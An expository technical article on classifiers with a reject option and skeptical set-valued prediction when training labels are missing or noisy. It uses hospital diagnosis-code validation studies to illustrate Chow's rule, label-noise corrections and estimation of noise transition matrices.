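# Reject options and skeptical set-valued classification when training labels are missing or noisy

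## What does it mean for a classifier to withhold a prediction, and how do labels go wrong?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new cases, such as diagnoses to patients or topics to documents. An ordinary classifier always gives an answer, even when the evidence is weak. There are two main ways to let it hold back. A classifier with a reject option estimates a single probability for a label and withholds its answer when that probability is not decisive enough. A skeptical classifier works with a set of plausible probabilities and keeps only the conclusions that hold under all of them, so it may return several possible answers. The choice between the two matters most when training labels are missing or wrong, because those faults affect every probability the classifier estimates.

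### Diagnoses as labels

Hospital diagnosis codes can be wrong or missing. When a patient leaves a public hospital in Madrid, a coder reads the discharge summary and enters a code for each diagnosis. *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* (Gómez-Coronado-Martín, Chacón-García and colleagues, 2026) checked the diabetes code for 2016 to 2025, when there were 4.7 million adult discharges. Reviewers who did not know how the hospital had coded each admission compared 1,568 files with laboratory criteria for the disease. Of the diabetes codes, 94.2% were correct. Only 79.3% of admissions with diabetes had the code, which leaves about 226,000 without it. The summary may omit conditions that have little bearing on the admission, and the coder never sees the patient. The laboratory criteria were strict, and seven of the 38 codes counted as wrong belonged to patients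 on glucose-lowering treatment whose files had no qualifying laboratory value.

Codes can also record conditions that patients don't have. Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026), in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*, reviewed charts for 23 chronic conditions at a large Los Angeles health system. Codes for hyperthyroidism were right in 63% of the sampled patients and codes for osteoporosis in 75%, though each figure comes from only about twenty charts. Doctors had often entered the osteoporosis code when they ordered the test or when the result was only borderline.

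Suppose a 76-year-old woman is in hospital with pneumonia. She has type 2 diabetes, bones that are thin but not osteoporotic, and a healthy thyroid. In the order diabetes, osteoporosis, hyperthyroidism, her true labels are (1,0,0). Her summary mentions the pneumonia and a bone scan, so her recorded labels are (0,1,0). A classifier trained on this record is given a patient with high blood sugar as an example of someone without diabetes.

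### Classes, labels and losses

In multi-class classification, each case has exactly one of several labels, such as pneumonia or stroke as the main reason for an admission. In multi-label classification, a case may have any combination of labels, including none. With m labels there are 2^m possible label vectors, or eight for the woman's three conditions and more than eight million for the 23 that Kang and colleagues reviewed.

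A classifier bases its answer on the posterior probability, which is the probability of a label (or of a whole vector of labels) given the features of the case, such as age, weight and blood sugar. A loss function measures how bad a mistake is. The zero-one loss is 0 if the prediction matches the truth exactly and 1 otherwise. The Hamming loss is the number of wrong labels, which some papers divide by m. The woman's record has a zero-one loss of 1 and a Hamming loss of 2 against her true labels. An empty record, (0,0,0), would have a loss of 1 under both.

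When the probabilities are known, the best prediction is the one with the smallest expected loss. For the zero-one loss, that is the most probable vector. For the Hamming loss, the classifier can go label by label and predict 1 wherever the posterior probability is at least one half. The two losses can have different best predictions. *Skeptical binary inferences in multi-label problems with sets of probabilities* (Carranza Alarcón and Destercke, 2022) gives an example with two labels, where the probability is 0.4 for (0,0), 0.3 for (0,1), 0 for (1,0) and 0.3 for (1,1). The most probable vector is (0,0). But the second label equals 1 with probability 0.6, so the best prediction under the Hamming loss is (0,1), with 0.7 expected wrong labels compared with 0.9 for (0,0).

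### Three ways to hold back

The bluntest way for a classifier to withhold a prediction is to refuse the whole case. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) represents such a model as a function that returns either a prediction or a special symbol, ∅, for refusal. A human expert can then take over the refused case. The survey separates ambiguity rejection, where the model cannot recover the right relation between features and label (for example, because sick and healthy patients may have similar features), from novelty rejection, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. Refusing the whole case suits a task with one answer, but it is wasteful when each case has 23 labels, because doubt about one label discards the predictions for the other 22.

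A classifier can instead abstain on individual labels by predicting a partial vector, which gives each label the value 1, 0 or * (abstain). A partial vector represents every complete vector that can be made by replacing each star with 0 or 1, so k stars leave 2^k possibilities. A doctor who receives (*,0,0) for the woman with pneumonia knows that only the first label is undecided, and that a blood test can settle it.

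Partial vectors cannot express every kind of doubt. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke give the example {(0,1),(1,0)}. Suppose the two labels are type 1 and type 2 diabetes, and the patient clearly has exactly one of them. The smallest partial vector that covers both answers is (*,*), which also allows (0,0) and (1,1), even though the evidence rules them out. A classifier can avoid this problem by returning any set of answers. For two labels there are 15 non-empty sets of vectors, and partial vectors can express nine of them; for three labels they can express 27 out of 255. However, a doctor can read a vector with two stars more easily than a list of a dozen combinations.

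### How labels go missing

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing, following a scheme that Donald Rubin published in 1976. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) applies this scheme to labels. Labels are missing completely at random when the cause is unrelated to the data, as when a disk failure erases a random fifth of the diagnoses. They are missing at random when the chance that a label is missing depends only on the observed data. For example, doctors may skip the glucose test for young, slim patients. If the features include age and weight, the recorded labels are still a representative sample among patients of the same age and weight.

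Labels are missing not at random when the chance that a label is missing depends on its value, as when a laboratory forwards only its positive findings. *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning* (2025) expresses this as a probability of a missing label that varies with the true class as well as with the features. If someone knows how it varies, a missing label is evidence about the class, so a missing result from this laboratory suggests a negative. If nobody knows, the records alone are not enough to work it out, because the values needed are the missing ones. The Madrid reviewers had to open 781 uncoded files to find out.

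Discharge records have no mark for a missing label. An omitted diabetes code looks the same as the absence of diabetes, so a classifier that treats it as 0 turns a missing label into a wrong one.

### How labels go wrong

Label noise is the general name for recorded training labels that differ from the true ones. Carranza Alarcón and Destercke simulate two kinds. With reversed labels, the experimenter picks a share q of the binary labels at random and switches each to its opposite. With redrawn labels, the experimenter replaces each selected label by a random draw that is 1 with probability β, so some of them keep their value by luck. A true 1 becomes a 0 with probability q(1 − β), and a true 0 becomes a 1 with probability qβ. Redrawing 40% of the labels with β = 0.5 therefore does the same damage as reversing 20%. (Their own word for redrawing is "flipping", which other authors use for any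 switched label.)

Reversal and redrawing distort probabilities differently. Suppose a share p of patients with certain features truly have a condition. After reversal, the recorded share is (1 − 2q)p + q, which moves towards one half as q grows and reaches it at q = 0.5, where the labels carry no information. After redrawing, the recorded share is (1 − q)p + qβ, which moves towards β as q grows. For example, if labels are redrawn with q = 0.8 and β = 0.2, a group in which 90% are ill is recorded as 34% ill.

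Class-dependent noise generalises both. The chance of an error depends on the true label and on nothing else, and a transition matrix lists the chances. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a case whose true label is i carries the recorded label j, so each row sums to 1. The sensitivity and specificity of the Madrid code supply a real one:

| | Code for diabetes | No code |
|---|---|---|
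| Diabetes | 0.793 | 0.207 |
| No diabetes | 0.015 | 0.985 |

Papers lay out the matrix differently. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) puts true labels in the rows, as here, while *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (2026) puts them in the columns, which transposes the matrix. In multi-label problems, each label needs its own matrix because error rates differ widely between conditions. In the hospital data that *Administrative health data validity* examines, the share of true cases with a code ranged from 3.0% to 89.7% across 17 conditions in 2022.

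With the error rates in the matrix, a patient whose true probability of diabetes is 0.6 has a probability of 0.6 × 0.793 + 0.4 × 0.015, or about 0.48, of having the code in her record. A classifier that reproduces such records perfectly will therefore put her probability of diabetes just below one half, when it should be above.

That calculation assumes that every patient with diabetes has the same risk of omission, which is seldom quite true. With case-dependent (or instance-dependent) noise, the chance of an error also varies with the features. For example, a blurry X-ray is easier to mislabel than a clear one (*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, 2026). The osteoporosis codes in Los Angeles fit this pattern, since doctors often entered the code for patients with only borderline test results. So do the labels in a chest X-ray benchmark, which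 come from a keyword search over hospital codes. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (2026) reports that only 11.1% of the benchmark's "tuberculosis-positive" patients have a diagnosis of tuberculosis. The search also matched codes for a skin-test reaction or a history of the disease, so a healthy person who had once taken the test was far more likely to be falsely labeled than one who had not.

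### A fair coin and a coin never tossed

A person who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5. A person with a possibly bent coin that they have never tossed may also say 0.5, because they have no reason to favour either side. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, use this example to distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Averaging over every possible bias of the untested coin, all equally likely, gives exactly 0.5, the same probability as for the fair coin. After eight heads in ten tosses, the same averaging gives the possibly bent coin a probability of 0.75 for heads, while the coin known to be fair stays at 0.5. A set of probabilities distinguishes the coins before any tosses, because it contains only 0.5 for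 the fair coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the other.

Labels missing completely at random add ordinary epistemic uncertainty. The classifier has fewer labeled examples, but the disease is no more random than before, so more records make up for the missing labels.

Labels missing for reasons related to their value are a worse problem. Suppose 100 patients have the same features, and 40 have a recorded label of 1, 40 have a recorded 0 and 20 have no label. If nobody knows why the 20 labels are missing, the true share of 1s may be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A million more records with the same pattern of missing labels would not narrow that interval. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only a different source of data can remove. In Young's example, all the training data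 come from a region where labels are fair coin flips, but the classifier must predict labels in another region, where a hidden bit determines them. No amount of data from the first region reveals the bit, but a single observation from the second does. The missing diabetes labels create the second kind of uncertainty, and the different source of data is the laboratory file.

Researchers disagree about whether label noise is aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. Many experimenters count it as aleatoric. *Position* (2026) describes a test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, that swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels in the training set. Measured aleatoric uncertainty rose and accuracy fell, which seems to support the aleatoric view, but the network was estimating how unpredictable the recorded labels were. Swapping labels does not make the true classes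 any harder to predict from the photographs. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the spread of the true outcome given the features, before any fault in data collection, and calls all remaining uncertainty epistemic. Under that definition, label noise is epistemic.

Which of the two readings applies depends on whether the error rates are known. Suppose that 40% of the labels were redrawn and that the recorded share of 1s in a group is 0.4. If β is known, we can solve the formula above for the true share, and a larger sample can make up for the precision lost to noise. If β may lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the true share may lie anywhere between 0.13 and 0.53, and a larger sample cannot show whether it is above or below one half. Reversed, redrawn or class-dependent noise with known rates therefore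 acts like extra randomness in the records. Unknown rates add epistemic uncertainty that only checked labels can remove. Case-dependent noise usually does too, because an average error rate does not determine the rate for a particular patient.

### One probability or several

Two patients show how the distinction affects when a classifier withholds a prediction. For the first, tens of thousands of carefully checked records put the probability of diabetes between 0.51 and 0.53. For the second, a few badly labelled records give a best estimate of 0.80, but any value from 0.45 to 0.95 remains plausible. A reject option based on the rule C. K. Chow published in 1970 uses only the single estimate, so it withholds a prediction for the first patient, at 0.52, and makes one for the second, at 0.80. A skeptical classifier uses the whole credal set, a convex set of probability distributions that here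 amounts to an interval. It predicts diabetes for the first patient, because every plausible value exceeds one half, and withholds a prediction for the second, because some plausible values fall below it.

Neither policy is plainly wrong. The first patient's diagnosis is close to a coin flip however good the records are, and a doctor may well want to know that. The second patient's 0.80 may owe more to a coder's habits than to the patient's health. When the training labels are in doubt, should a classifier withhold a prediction because one probability is near the boundary, or because several plausible probabilities lead to different predictions?

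## How does a reject option decide, and what does label noise do to it?

A reject option compares the risk of a wrong answer with the penalty for giving no answer. C. K. Chow published the best rule for this comparison in papers from 1957 and 1970. The rule assumes the true probabilities are known, so label noise harms it by changing the probabilities it uses.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong prediction costs 1, a correct one costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. A patient has diabetes with probability p. Predicting diabetes costs 1 − p on average, and predicting its absence costs p. The better of the two predictions costs min(p, 1 − p), so the classifier should abstain when

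min(p, 1 − p) > c

and otherwise predict the more probable answer. With c = 0.2, it predicts diabetes from p = 0.8 upwards, predicts no diabetes up to p = 0.2, and abstains in between. Since min(p, 1 − p) never exceeds one half, a classifier with a cost of 0.5 or more never abstains. With several classes the same reasoning applies to the most probable class, and the classifier abstains when that class has a probability below 1 − c.

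The rule depends only on which side of two thresholds, c and 1 − c, the probability p falls, so it does not need exact probabilities. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) point out that with c = 0.2 it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both lie above 0.8. They use this to build a reject option from two ordinary classifiers, one that decides whether p exceeds c and one that decides whether p exceeds 1 − c.

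A missed case and a false alarm can have different losses. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states that, for any loss, a classifier should find the prediction with the smallest expected loss and abstain if that loss is greater than the loss for abstaining. Suppose a missed case of diabetes has a loss of 5, a false alarm 1 and abstaining 0.5. If p is the probability of diabetes, predicting absence has an expected loss of 5p and predicting diabetes has an expected loss of 1 − p. The classifier should predict absence up to p = 0.1, predict diabetes from p = 0.5, and abstain in between, so the abstention interval is no longer centred on one half.

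### Choosing the threshold without a cost

A hospital may be unable to say what an unanswered case costs compared with a misdiagnosis. Franc and colleagues therefore compare Chow's cost-based model with two others. Both use the selective risk, which is the average loss on the cases that the classifier answers. In the bounded-improvement model, which Pietraszek proposed in 2005, the user sets the highest selective risk they will tolerate, and the classifier answers as many cases as it can within that limit. In the bounded-coverage model, the user sets the smallest acceptable acceptance rate, and the classifier makes the selective risk as low as it can. ("Coverage" there means the acceptance rate.)

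Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of rule is optimal in all three models. The classifier finds the prediction with the smallest expected loss, gives it when that loss is below a threshold, abstains when the loss is above it, and may have to choose between the two at random when the loss is exactly on the threshold. The models differ only in how they set the threshold. In the cost-based model, it equals the cost of abstaining. In the bounded-coverage model, it is the expected loss below which the required share of cases falls. In the bounded-improvement model, it is at least as high as the target risk, and usually higher.

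Suppose four equally large groups of patients have a 2%, 10%, 20% and 40% chance of a wrong prediction, and the target selective risk is 10%. The first two groups average 6%, and adding the whole third group would raise the average to 10.7%. The classifier therefore answers for a random 80% of the third group, which brings the average to exactly 10%. It answers 70% of all cases. The threshold is 20%, twice the target, because the safest patients make up for the riskier ones. Asking for a 70% acceptance rate would give the same rule. So would setting the rejection cost to c = 0.2, except that any share of the third group would then be equally good.

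For a given acceptance rate, the classifier only needs to rank cases correctly by risk. Franc and colleagues call any score that preserves this ranking a proper uncertainty score. Whether label noise changes the ranking therefore matters as much as whether it changes the probabilities.

Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, recounts an objection to such thresholds by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, who argue that abstaining on low confidence is generally suboptimal unless the learned classifier is already the best possible one. They train a separate function to decide when to abstain. Franc and colleagues also show that for any fixed classifier, good or bad, the best policy is a threshold on that classifier's true expected loss. The two positions are close because a classifier's own confidence score may be a poor estimate of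 that loss. Noisy labels make the estimate worse.

### Abstaining on individual labels

Nguyen and Hüllermeier (2020) extend Chow's idea to partial vectors in *Reliable Multilabel Classification*. Their loss is an ordinary loss on the labels the classifier commits to, plus a penalty f(a), where a is the number of labels it leaves open. With the Hamming loss and the linear penalty f(a) = a·c, the total is a sum over labels, so Chow's rule applies to each label separately, and the classifier commits to label i when min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ) ≤ c. If the woman with pneumonia has probabilities of 0.75, 0.10 and 0.05 for diabetes, osteoporosis and hyperthyroidism, then c = 0.2 gives the partial vector (*,0,0).

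A linear penalty adds as much for the tenth open label as for the first. This is often unrealistic, since a doctor who draws blood for one test can add a second at little extra cost. Nguyen and Hüllermeier also use the concave penalty f(a) = a·m·c/(m + a), where a is the number of open labels and m is the total number of labels. The first open label adds nearly c when m is large, and each further one adds less. If the classifier leaves every label open, the penalty is m·c/2, half the linear penalty at the same c.

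The labels can then no longer be decided independently, because the penalty for leaving one open depends on how many others are left open. Suppose a patient has four possible conditions, the better guess on each has a 0.05, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.38 chance of being wrong, and c = 0.5. Committing to all four gives 1.08 expected errors. Leaving only the most doubtful one open gives 0.70 expected errors plus a penalty of 0.40, for a total of 1.10. Leaving the three most doubtful open gives 0.05 + 0.86 = 0.91, the smallest total. A procedure that left labels open one at a time and stopped when the total rose would leave none open.

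Finding the exact solution still takes little computation. The classifier sorts the labels by min(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ), computes the total expected loss of committing to the d most certain labels for each d, and chooses the d with the lowest total. Sorting takes most of the time, so the number of steps grows as m log m. The 23 conditions that Kang and colleagues reviewed have about 94 billion possible partial vectors, but the procedure compares only one for each possible d.

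Under the Hamming loss, the best partial prediction always abstains on the most uncertain labels. This is not true of every loss. Under the rank loss, which counts pairs of labels in the wrong order, the best partial ranking of independent labels keeps the top and bottom and drops labels from the middle, which are not always the most uncertain. Under the F-measure, which combines precision and recall, replacing a wrong prediction with an abstention can lower the score.

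Nguyen and Hüllermeier tested the method on six benchmark datasets with between 6 and 174 labels, using a separate logistic regression for each label. The total loss was often much lower than the loss from committing to every label or leaving every label open. As c rose, the classifier left fewer labels open, until it left none open at c = 0.5 with the linear penalty and at c = 1 with the concave one. At c = 1, the concave penalty is at least a/2 when a labels are open, while guessing those labels adds at most a/2 to the expected loss. They used the benchmark labels unchanged, so the experiments show the gain from partial abstention when the probabilities are about as good as the data allow.

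### What reversed labels do

If a share q of the labels is reversed, a classifier that learns the recorded labels perfectly estimates (1 − 2q)p + q instead of p. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) shows that this multiplies the distance from one half by 1 − 2q. For q below one half, the distance keeps its sign, so the more probable answer stays the same and ordinary classification is unharmed. A reject option uses thresholds other than one half, and these are no longer correct for the shrunken estimates.

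If p = 0.9, c = 0.2 and q = 0.2, the true chance that a prediction of diabetes is wrong is 0.1, so the classifier should make that prediction. But the recorded probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74, so the chance of error appears to be 0.26. This is above 0.2, so the classifier abstains. It would abstain for almost everybody, because even a patient who certainly has diabetes has a recorded probability of only 0.8, exactly on the threshold.

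The repair is to shrink the threshold in the same way. Reversal turns the risk min(p, 1 − p) into (1 − 2q)·min(p, 1 − p) + q, so comparing the true risk with c is the same as comparing the recorded risk with a corrected cost

c′ = (1 − 2q)c + q.

Here c′ = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.32. The recorded risk of 0.26 is below c′, so the classifier predicts diabetes, as it should. The corrected cost is the same abstention cost, expressed on the scale of the recorded probabilities.

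Without the correction, the classifier predicts a label only when the true risk of error is at most (c − q)/(1 − 2q). The table gives that limit for several costs and noise rates.

| Cost c | No noise | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0 | always abstains | always abstains |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 | always abstains |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0 |
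| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Label noise does the most damage when c, the cost of abstaining, is small. The gap between c and c′ is q(1 − 2c), which is nearly q when c is small and shrinks to zero as c approaches one half. A small c is typical of the settings that most need a reject option, such as medicine, where a referral does far less harm than a misdiagnosis.

Reversed labels make a target for the selective risk fail in the same way as a rejection cost. Measured on recorded labels, the selective risk cannot fall below q, the share of labels reversed. With 20% of labels reversed, no classifier can meet a target of 10%, and a user who wants a true selective risk of 10% has to set the target to 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.26. A target for the acceptance rate needs no adjustment, because reversal does not change the ranking of cases by risk. With enough data, a classifier told to answer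 the safest 70% of cases selects the same cases with or without reversed labels.

One can also correct the probabilities and leave the threshold alone. Novello and Tonello (2025), in *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization*, do this after training. They subtract from each class's estimated probability the chance that a case of another class is given that class's label. In the example, 0.74 and 0.26 become 0.54 and 0.06. This is enough to pick the right class, which is the method's purpose, but a reject option with c = 0.2 would still abstain at 0.54. For rejection, the corrected values must also be divided by 1 − 2q, which restores 0.9 and 0.1.

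Their formula also covers more than two classes. Suppose there are ten classes and each label has a 20% chance of changing to one of the other nine, all equally likely. A true probability of 0.8 becomes a recorded probability of about 0.64, so a classifier with c = 0.2 should answer when its largest recorded probability is at least that high.

Correcting for label noise does not restore the precision that noise removes. For example, a classifier might estimate a probability from the share of diabetic patients in a group. If the true share is 0.9 and 20% of labels are reversed, the corrected estimate needs about six times as many records as an estimate from clean labels to have the same standard error. With 100 records, the standard error is 0.07 for the corrected estimate and 0.03 for clean labels.

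Underestimating the noise rate makes the classifier abstain too often, and overestimating it makes the classifier abstain too rarely. If abstaining costs 0.2 and the true noise rate is 0.2, a user who assumes a rate of 0.1 gets a corrected cost of 0.26, and the classifier commits only when the true risk is at most 0.1. A user who assumes 0.3 gets a corrected cost of 0.38, and the classifier commits at true risks of up to 0.3. Overestimating the noise is therefore the more dangerous mistake for a hospital that fears misdiagnosis.

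### Redrawn, omitted and missing labels

Suppose each label is redrawn with probability q, and a redrawn label is positive with probability β. The probability of a positive label then changes from p to (1 − q)p + qβ. When β = 0.5, this is equivalent to flipping labels with probability q/2, so a single corrected rejection cost is enough to account for the noise. Other values of β shift the point where the two labels are equally likely, and the classifier may then choose the wrong label with high confidence.

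In the earlier case of q = 0.8 and β = 0.2, a patient with true probability p has a recorded probability of 0.2p + 0.16, which always lies between 0.16 and 0.36. A classifier with c = 0.35 predicts 0 when the recorded probability is below 0.35, so it classifies a patient with p = 0.9, whose recorded probability is 0.34, as healthy. It abstains only when p is above 0.95, for the patients most likely to be ill, and it never predicts the disease.

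Holding the acceptance rate fixed does not help here, because redrawing also changes which cases look safest. A patient with p = 0.5 has a recorded probability of 0.26, so a prediction of 0 looks safer for her than for a patient with a recorded probability of 0.34, who is very probably ill. A classifier that answers the apparently safest cases would therefore answer for her first, even though she is as likely to be ill as not.

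Both thresholds must be converted to the scale of the recorded labels. For class-dependent noise, let u be the chance that a true 1 is recorded as 0, and v the chance that a true 0 is recorded as 1. If u + v is below 1, the recorded probability is (1 − u − v)p + v, and the classifier should abstain when this probability lies between (1 − u − v)c + v and (1 − u − v)(1 − c) + v. In the redrawn example the interval runs from 0.23 to 0.29, so the patient at 0.34 is correctly predicted as 1. No single abstention cost can produce this interval, because it is not centred on one half. The two-classifier construction of Charoenphakdee and colleagues can produce it, because each classifier's threshold can be moved separately. The interval is only 0.06 wide, compared with 0.30 on the true scale, so a small error in the estimated probability can move a patient from one side of it to the other.

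Omitted diagnosis codes fit the same formula. The error rates of the Madrid diabetes code, u = 0.207 and v = 0.015, give a recorded probability of 0.778p + 0.015, which is at most 0.793. With c = 0.2, a classifier that reproduced these recorded probabilities perfectly would never predict diabetes, because no patient's recorded probability reaches 0.8. It would abstain on even the patients most certain to have diabetes, yet predict "no diabetes" for patients whose true probability is as high as 0.24. The corrected rule abstains when the recorded probability is between 0.17 and 0.64.

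In multi-label problems, each label needs its own pair of thresholds and its own transition matrix. Noise can also put labels in the wrong order during the sorting step that the concave penalty relies on. If 20% of the osteoporosis labels are reversed, a true risk of 0.10 appears as 0.26, and the classifier will leave osteoporosis open before an accurately recorded condition with a risk of 0.25. The classifier should therefore sort by corrected probabilities.

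Case-dependent noise is harder, because the thresholds differ between patients. Suppose 40% of blurry X-rays and 10% of sharp ones have reversed labels, and a blurry and a sharp image both have a recorded probability of 0.58. The true probabilities are 0.9 for the blurry image and 0.6 for the sharp one, so with c = 0.2 the classifier should commit on the blurry image and abstain on the sharp one. If the two kinds are equally common, a correction based on the average rate of 25% gives 0.66 for both, and the classifier abstains on both.

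Labels that are missing completely at random, and known to be missing, change none of these thresholds, because the posterior probability stays at p. They only make the estimate of p less stable. In a group where 60% of patients have diabetes, a classifier with c = 0.2 should abstain. If it estimates p as the share of diabetes cases among ten labelled records, there is about a one in six chance that eight or more show diabetes and it predicts diabetes instead. With a hundred labelled records, this almost never happens. Losing 90% of the labels makes the decisions more erratic but no more cautious, because Chow's rule ignores how many labels the estimate is based on.

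### Estimating the noise rates

Every correction depends on knowing u and v, which cannot always be estimated from the records alone. For example, the highest recorded share of diabetes in any group of patients might be 0.8. This could be because everyone in that group has diabetes but 20% of their codes are missing, or because the codes are perfect and the true share is 0.8. With c = 0.15, a classifier should commit on that group in the first case and abstain in the second, but more records of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases.

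An audit can supply the error rates. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* takes them from a small set of expert-checked labels and takes the recorded probabilities from a large noisy set. Its method then places the one-half boundary at (1 − u + v)/2 on the recorded scale, or about 0.40 for the Madrid code. It relabels only the training cases that lie beyond a safety margin around this boundary, which is in effect a reject option for the training labels. For the ambiguous cases, it either sends the most informative ones to experts for labeling or draws provisional labels at random during training.

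Without an audit, an estimator needs an assumption about the true labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) assumes that each class has "perfect examples", cases that belong to it with certainty, which later authors call anchor points. Among patients who certainly have diabetes, the probability that a code is recorded is 1 − u. The procedure trains a network on the noisy labels, finds the case with the highest estimated probability for a class, and uses the network's output for that case as the estimate of the error rates. The estimated error rates for a class therefore depend on the network's output for a single case, and because that case is chosen for having the highest estimate, the network is likely to have overestimated its probability.

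*Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, from September 2026, uses a group of cases instead of a single case. For each class, the method learns a selection function that accepts at least a set share γ of all cases and minimizes the proportion of accepted cases recorded with a different label. This is one-sided selective classification, a reject option that can only answer with one fixed class. The method then counts the recorded labels in the accepted group. If nearly everyone in the group truly has diabetes, the share without a diabetes code is close to u. If 2% of the group did not have diabetes, the Madrid code's sensitivity would appear to be 0.777 instead of its true value of 0.793.

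The paper proves a bound on the error for a finite sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated rate for the class is within

C(R + ε) + √(2 ln(K/δ)/n)

of the true one. Here K is the number of classes and n the number of accepted cases in the records used for counting. R is the smallest proportion of outsiders that any group with the required share could contain, and ε measures how far the learned selection falls short of the best one. The constant C is 2 divided by the margin between the chance that a member of the class carries its label and the chance that a member of another class does. For the Madrid code the margin is 0.793 − 0.015 = 0.778, so C is about 2.6. With 10,000 accepted cases, δ = 0.05, R = 0.01 and a perfect selection, the bound is about 0.05, roughly half of it from outsiders and half from chance.

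Choosing the share γ means trading one half against the other, because a smaller group can be purer, which lowers R, but contains fewer cases to count. If even the smallest groups are impure, R never reaches zero, and the estimate keeps a bias that more data cannot remove. This bias quantifies the ambiguity behind the 0.8 ceiling.

The paper also derives a bound for the anchor-point method, which includes the error of a probability estimate at a single point. In the worst case, this error shrinks very slowly as data is added when there are many features. With ten features and a moderately smooth probability function, halving it can take about 4,000 times as much data, compared with four times as much to halve the chance term of the new bound.

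There are two algorithms for learning which cases to accept. One trains an ordinary classifier to recognise the recorded label and accepts the cases with the highest scores. The other trains a series of classifiers with different penalties for rejection and keeps the one whose accepted cases are purest. The first algorithm's guarantee has such large constants that, with a million records set aside for counting, it is vacuous until about 21,000 cases are accepted. For the second, the chance term falls to about 0.04 with 10,000 accepted cases, if the algorithm tries a hundred different penalties.

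In experiments on images of handwritten digits and a dataset of letters, the errors of both algorithms fell with more data at a similar rate to those of an oracle that started from the true matrix, while the error of the anchor-point method levelled off. The paper acknowledges that its approach has to solve a separate problem for each class and may struggle with rare classes, which is a serious limit for diagnoses. It also acknowledges that the approach assumes the chance of a label error does not vary with the features, so it would average over the blurry and the sharp X-rays.

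### Training on noisy labels without a correction

Earlier work tried to make training resistant to noise. Many classifiers learn by minimising the hinge loss, which keeps growing the further a case lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so a single mislabelled patient far from the boundary can move it a long way. A ramp loss limits this effect because it stops growing past a certain point. *Double Ramp Loss Based Reject Option Classifier* (Manwani, Desai and colleagues, 2013) adapts it to reject options by using two ramps. The loss rises to about c, the penalty for abstaining, at the edge of the region where the classifier abstains. It stays flat inside that region, then rises to about 1 where the classifier commits to the wrong answer.

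*Sparse Reject Option Classifier Using Successive Linear Programming* (Shah and Manwani, 2019) modifies this classifier to depend on fewer training cases and tests it with 10%, 20% and 30% uniform label noise. At 10%, the average loss barely rose. With more noise, the region of abstention widened when the penalty for abstaining was low, and abstentions accounted for most of the loss. When the penalty was high, the classifier still performed well and beat three other reject classifiers built on support vector machines. One of those, with the reject option embedded in its training, did significantly worse at every penalty and noise rate.

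The formula for the corrected cost predicts this pattern. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* explains why bounded losses help in ordinary classification. When a share q of labels is reversed, the expected loss of a prediction is 1 − 2q times its clean value, plus q times the sum of its losses under the two possible labels. If that sum is the same for every prediction, as it is for the ordinary ramp loss, noise adds a constant and the best classifier does not change. With a reject option, the sum is 1 for a prediction, which is right under one label and wrong under the other, but 2c for an abstention. Noise therefore gives abstention an advantage of q(1 − 2c), and the double ramp loss has the same imbalance. Bounding the loss limits the influence of individual mislabelled patients but does not remove this advantage.

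Charoenphakdee and colleagues ran a broader test with 25% of the training labels flipped and rejection costs c from 0.10 to 0.40. In the two-class problems, a classifier that reproduced the recorded probabilities perfectly would abstain on every case when c was below 0.25, and lose c each time. Some methods lost more than that, so they were answering cases they should have rejected. Their own method with the sigmoid loss, a smooth relative of the ramp loss, did best in most cases, although the hinge loss had done better on clean labels in the two-class problems. Their theory does not explain the sigmoid loss's advantage under noise. It guarantees only that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training leads to Chow's rule for the labels supplied, which is the wrong rule when those labels are noisy. The two-class experiments used linear models, and a model too simple to reproduce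 the recorded probabilities exactly may do better under noise.

### What the consistency theorems assume

Minimising a classifier's errors and abstentions directly is intractable for most kinds of model, so training minimises a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. A consistency theorem guarantees that driving the surrogate loss to its minimum also drives the real loss to its minimum. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) notes that the classical version, Bayes consistency, applies to the minimum over all possible functions. Real classifiers come from a restricted family, for which the guarantee can fail. Long and Servedio showed in 2013 that a linear classifier trained with a Bayes-consistent loss can keep making errors on data that a line separates perfectly, while a loss without that property leads to zero error.

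Mao proves stronger results for abstention, including for losses that train a deep network to abstain. For a specific family of classifiers and a finite amount of training, the results bound the excess real loss by a function of the excess surrogate loss. The bound includes a correction term, the minimizability gap, which measures the extra loss from having to fit all cases with one function from the family. The gap is zero when every function is allowed. The theorems do not require the model to be rich enough to represent the true probabilities.

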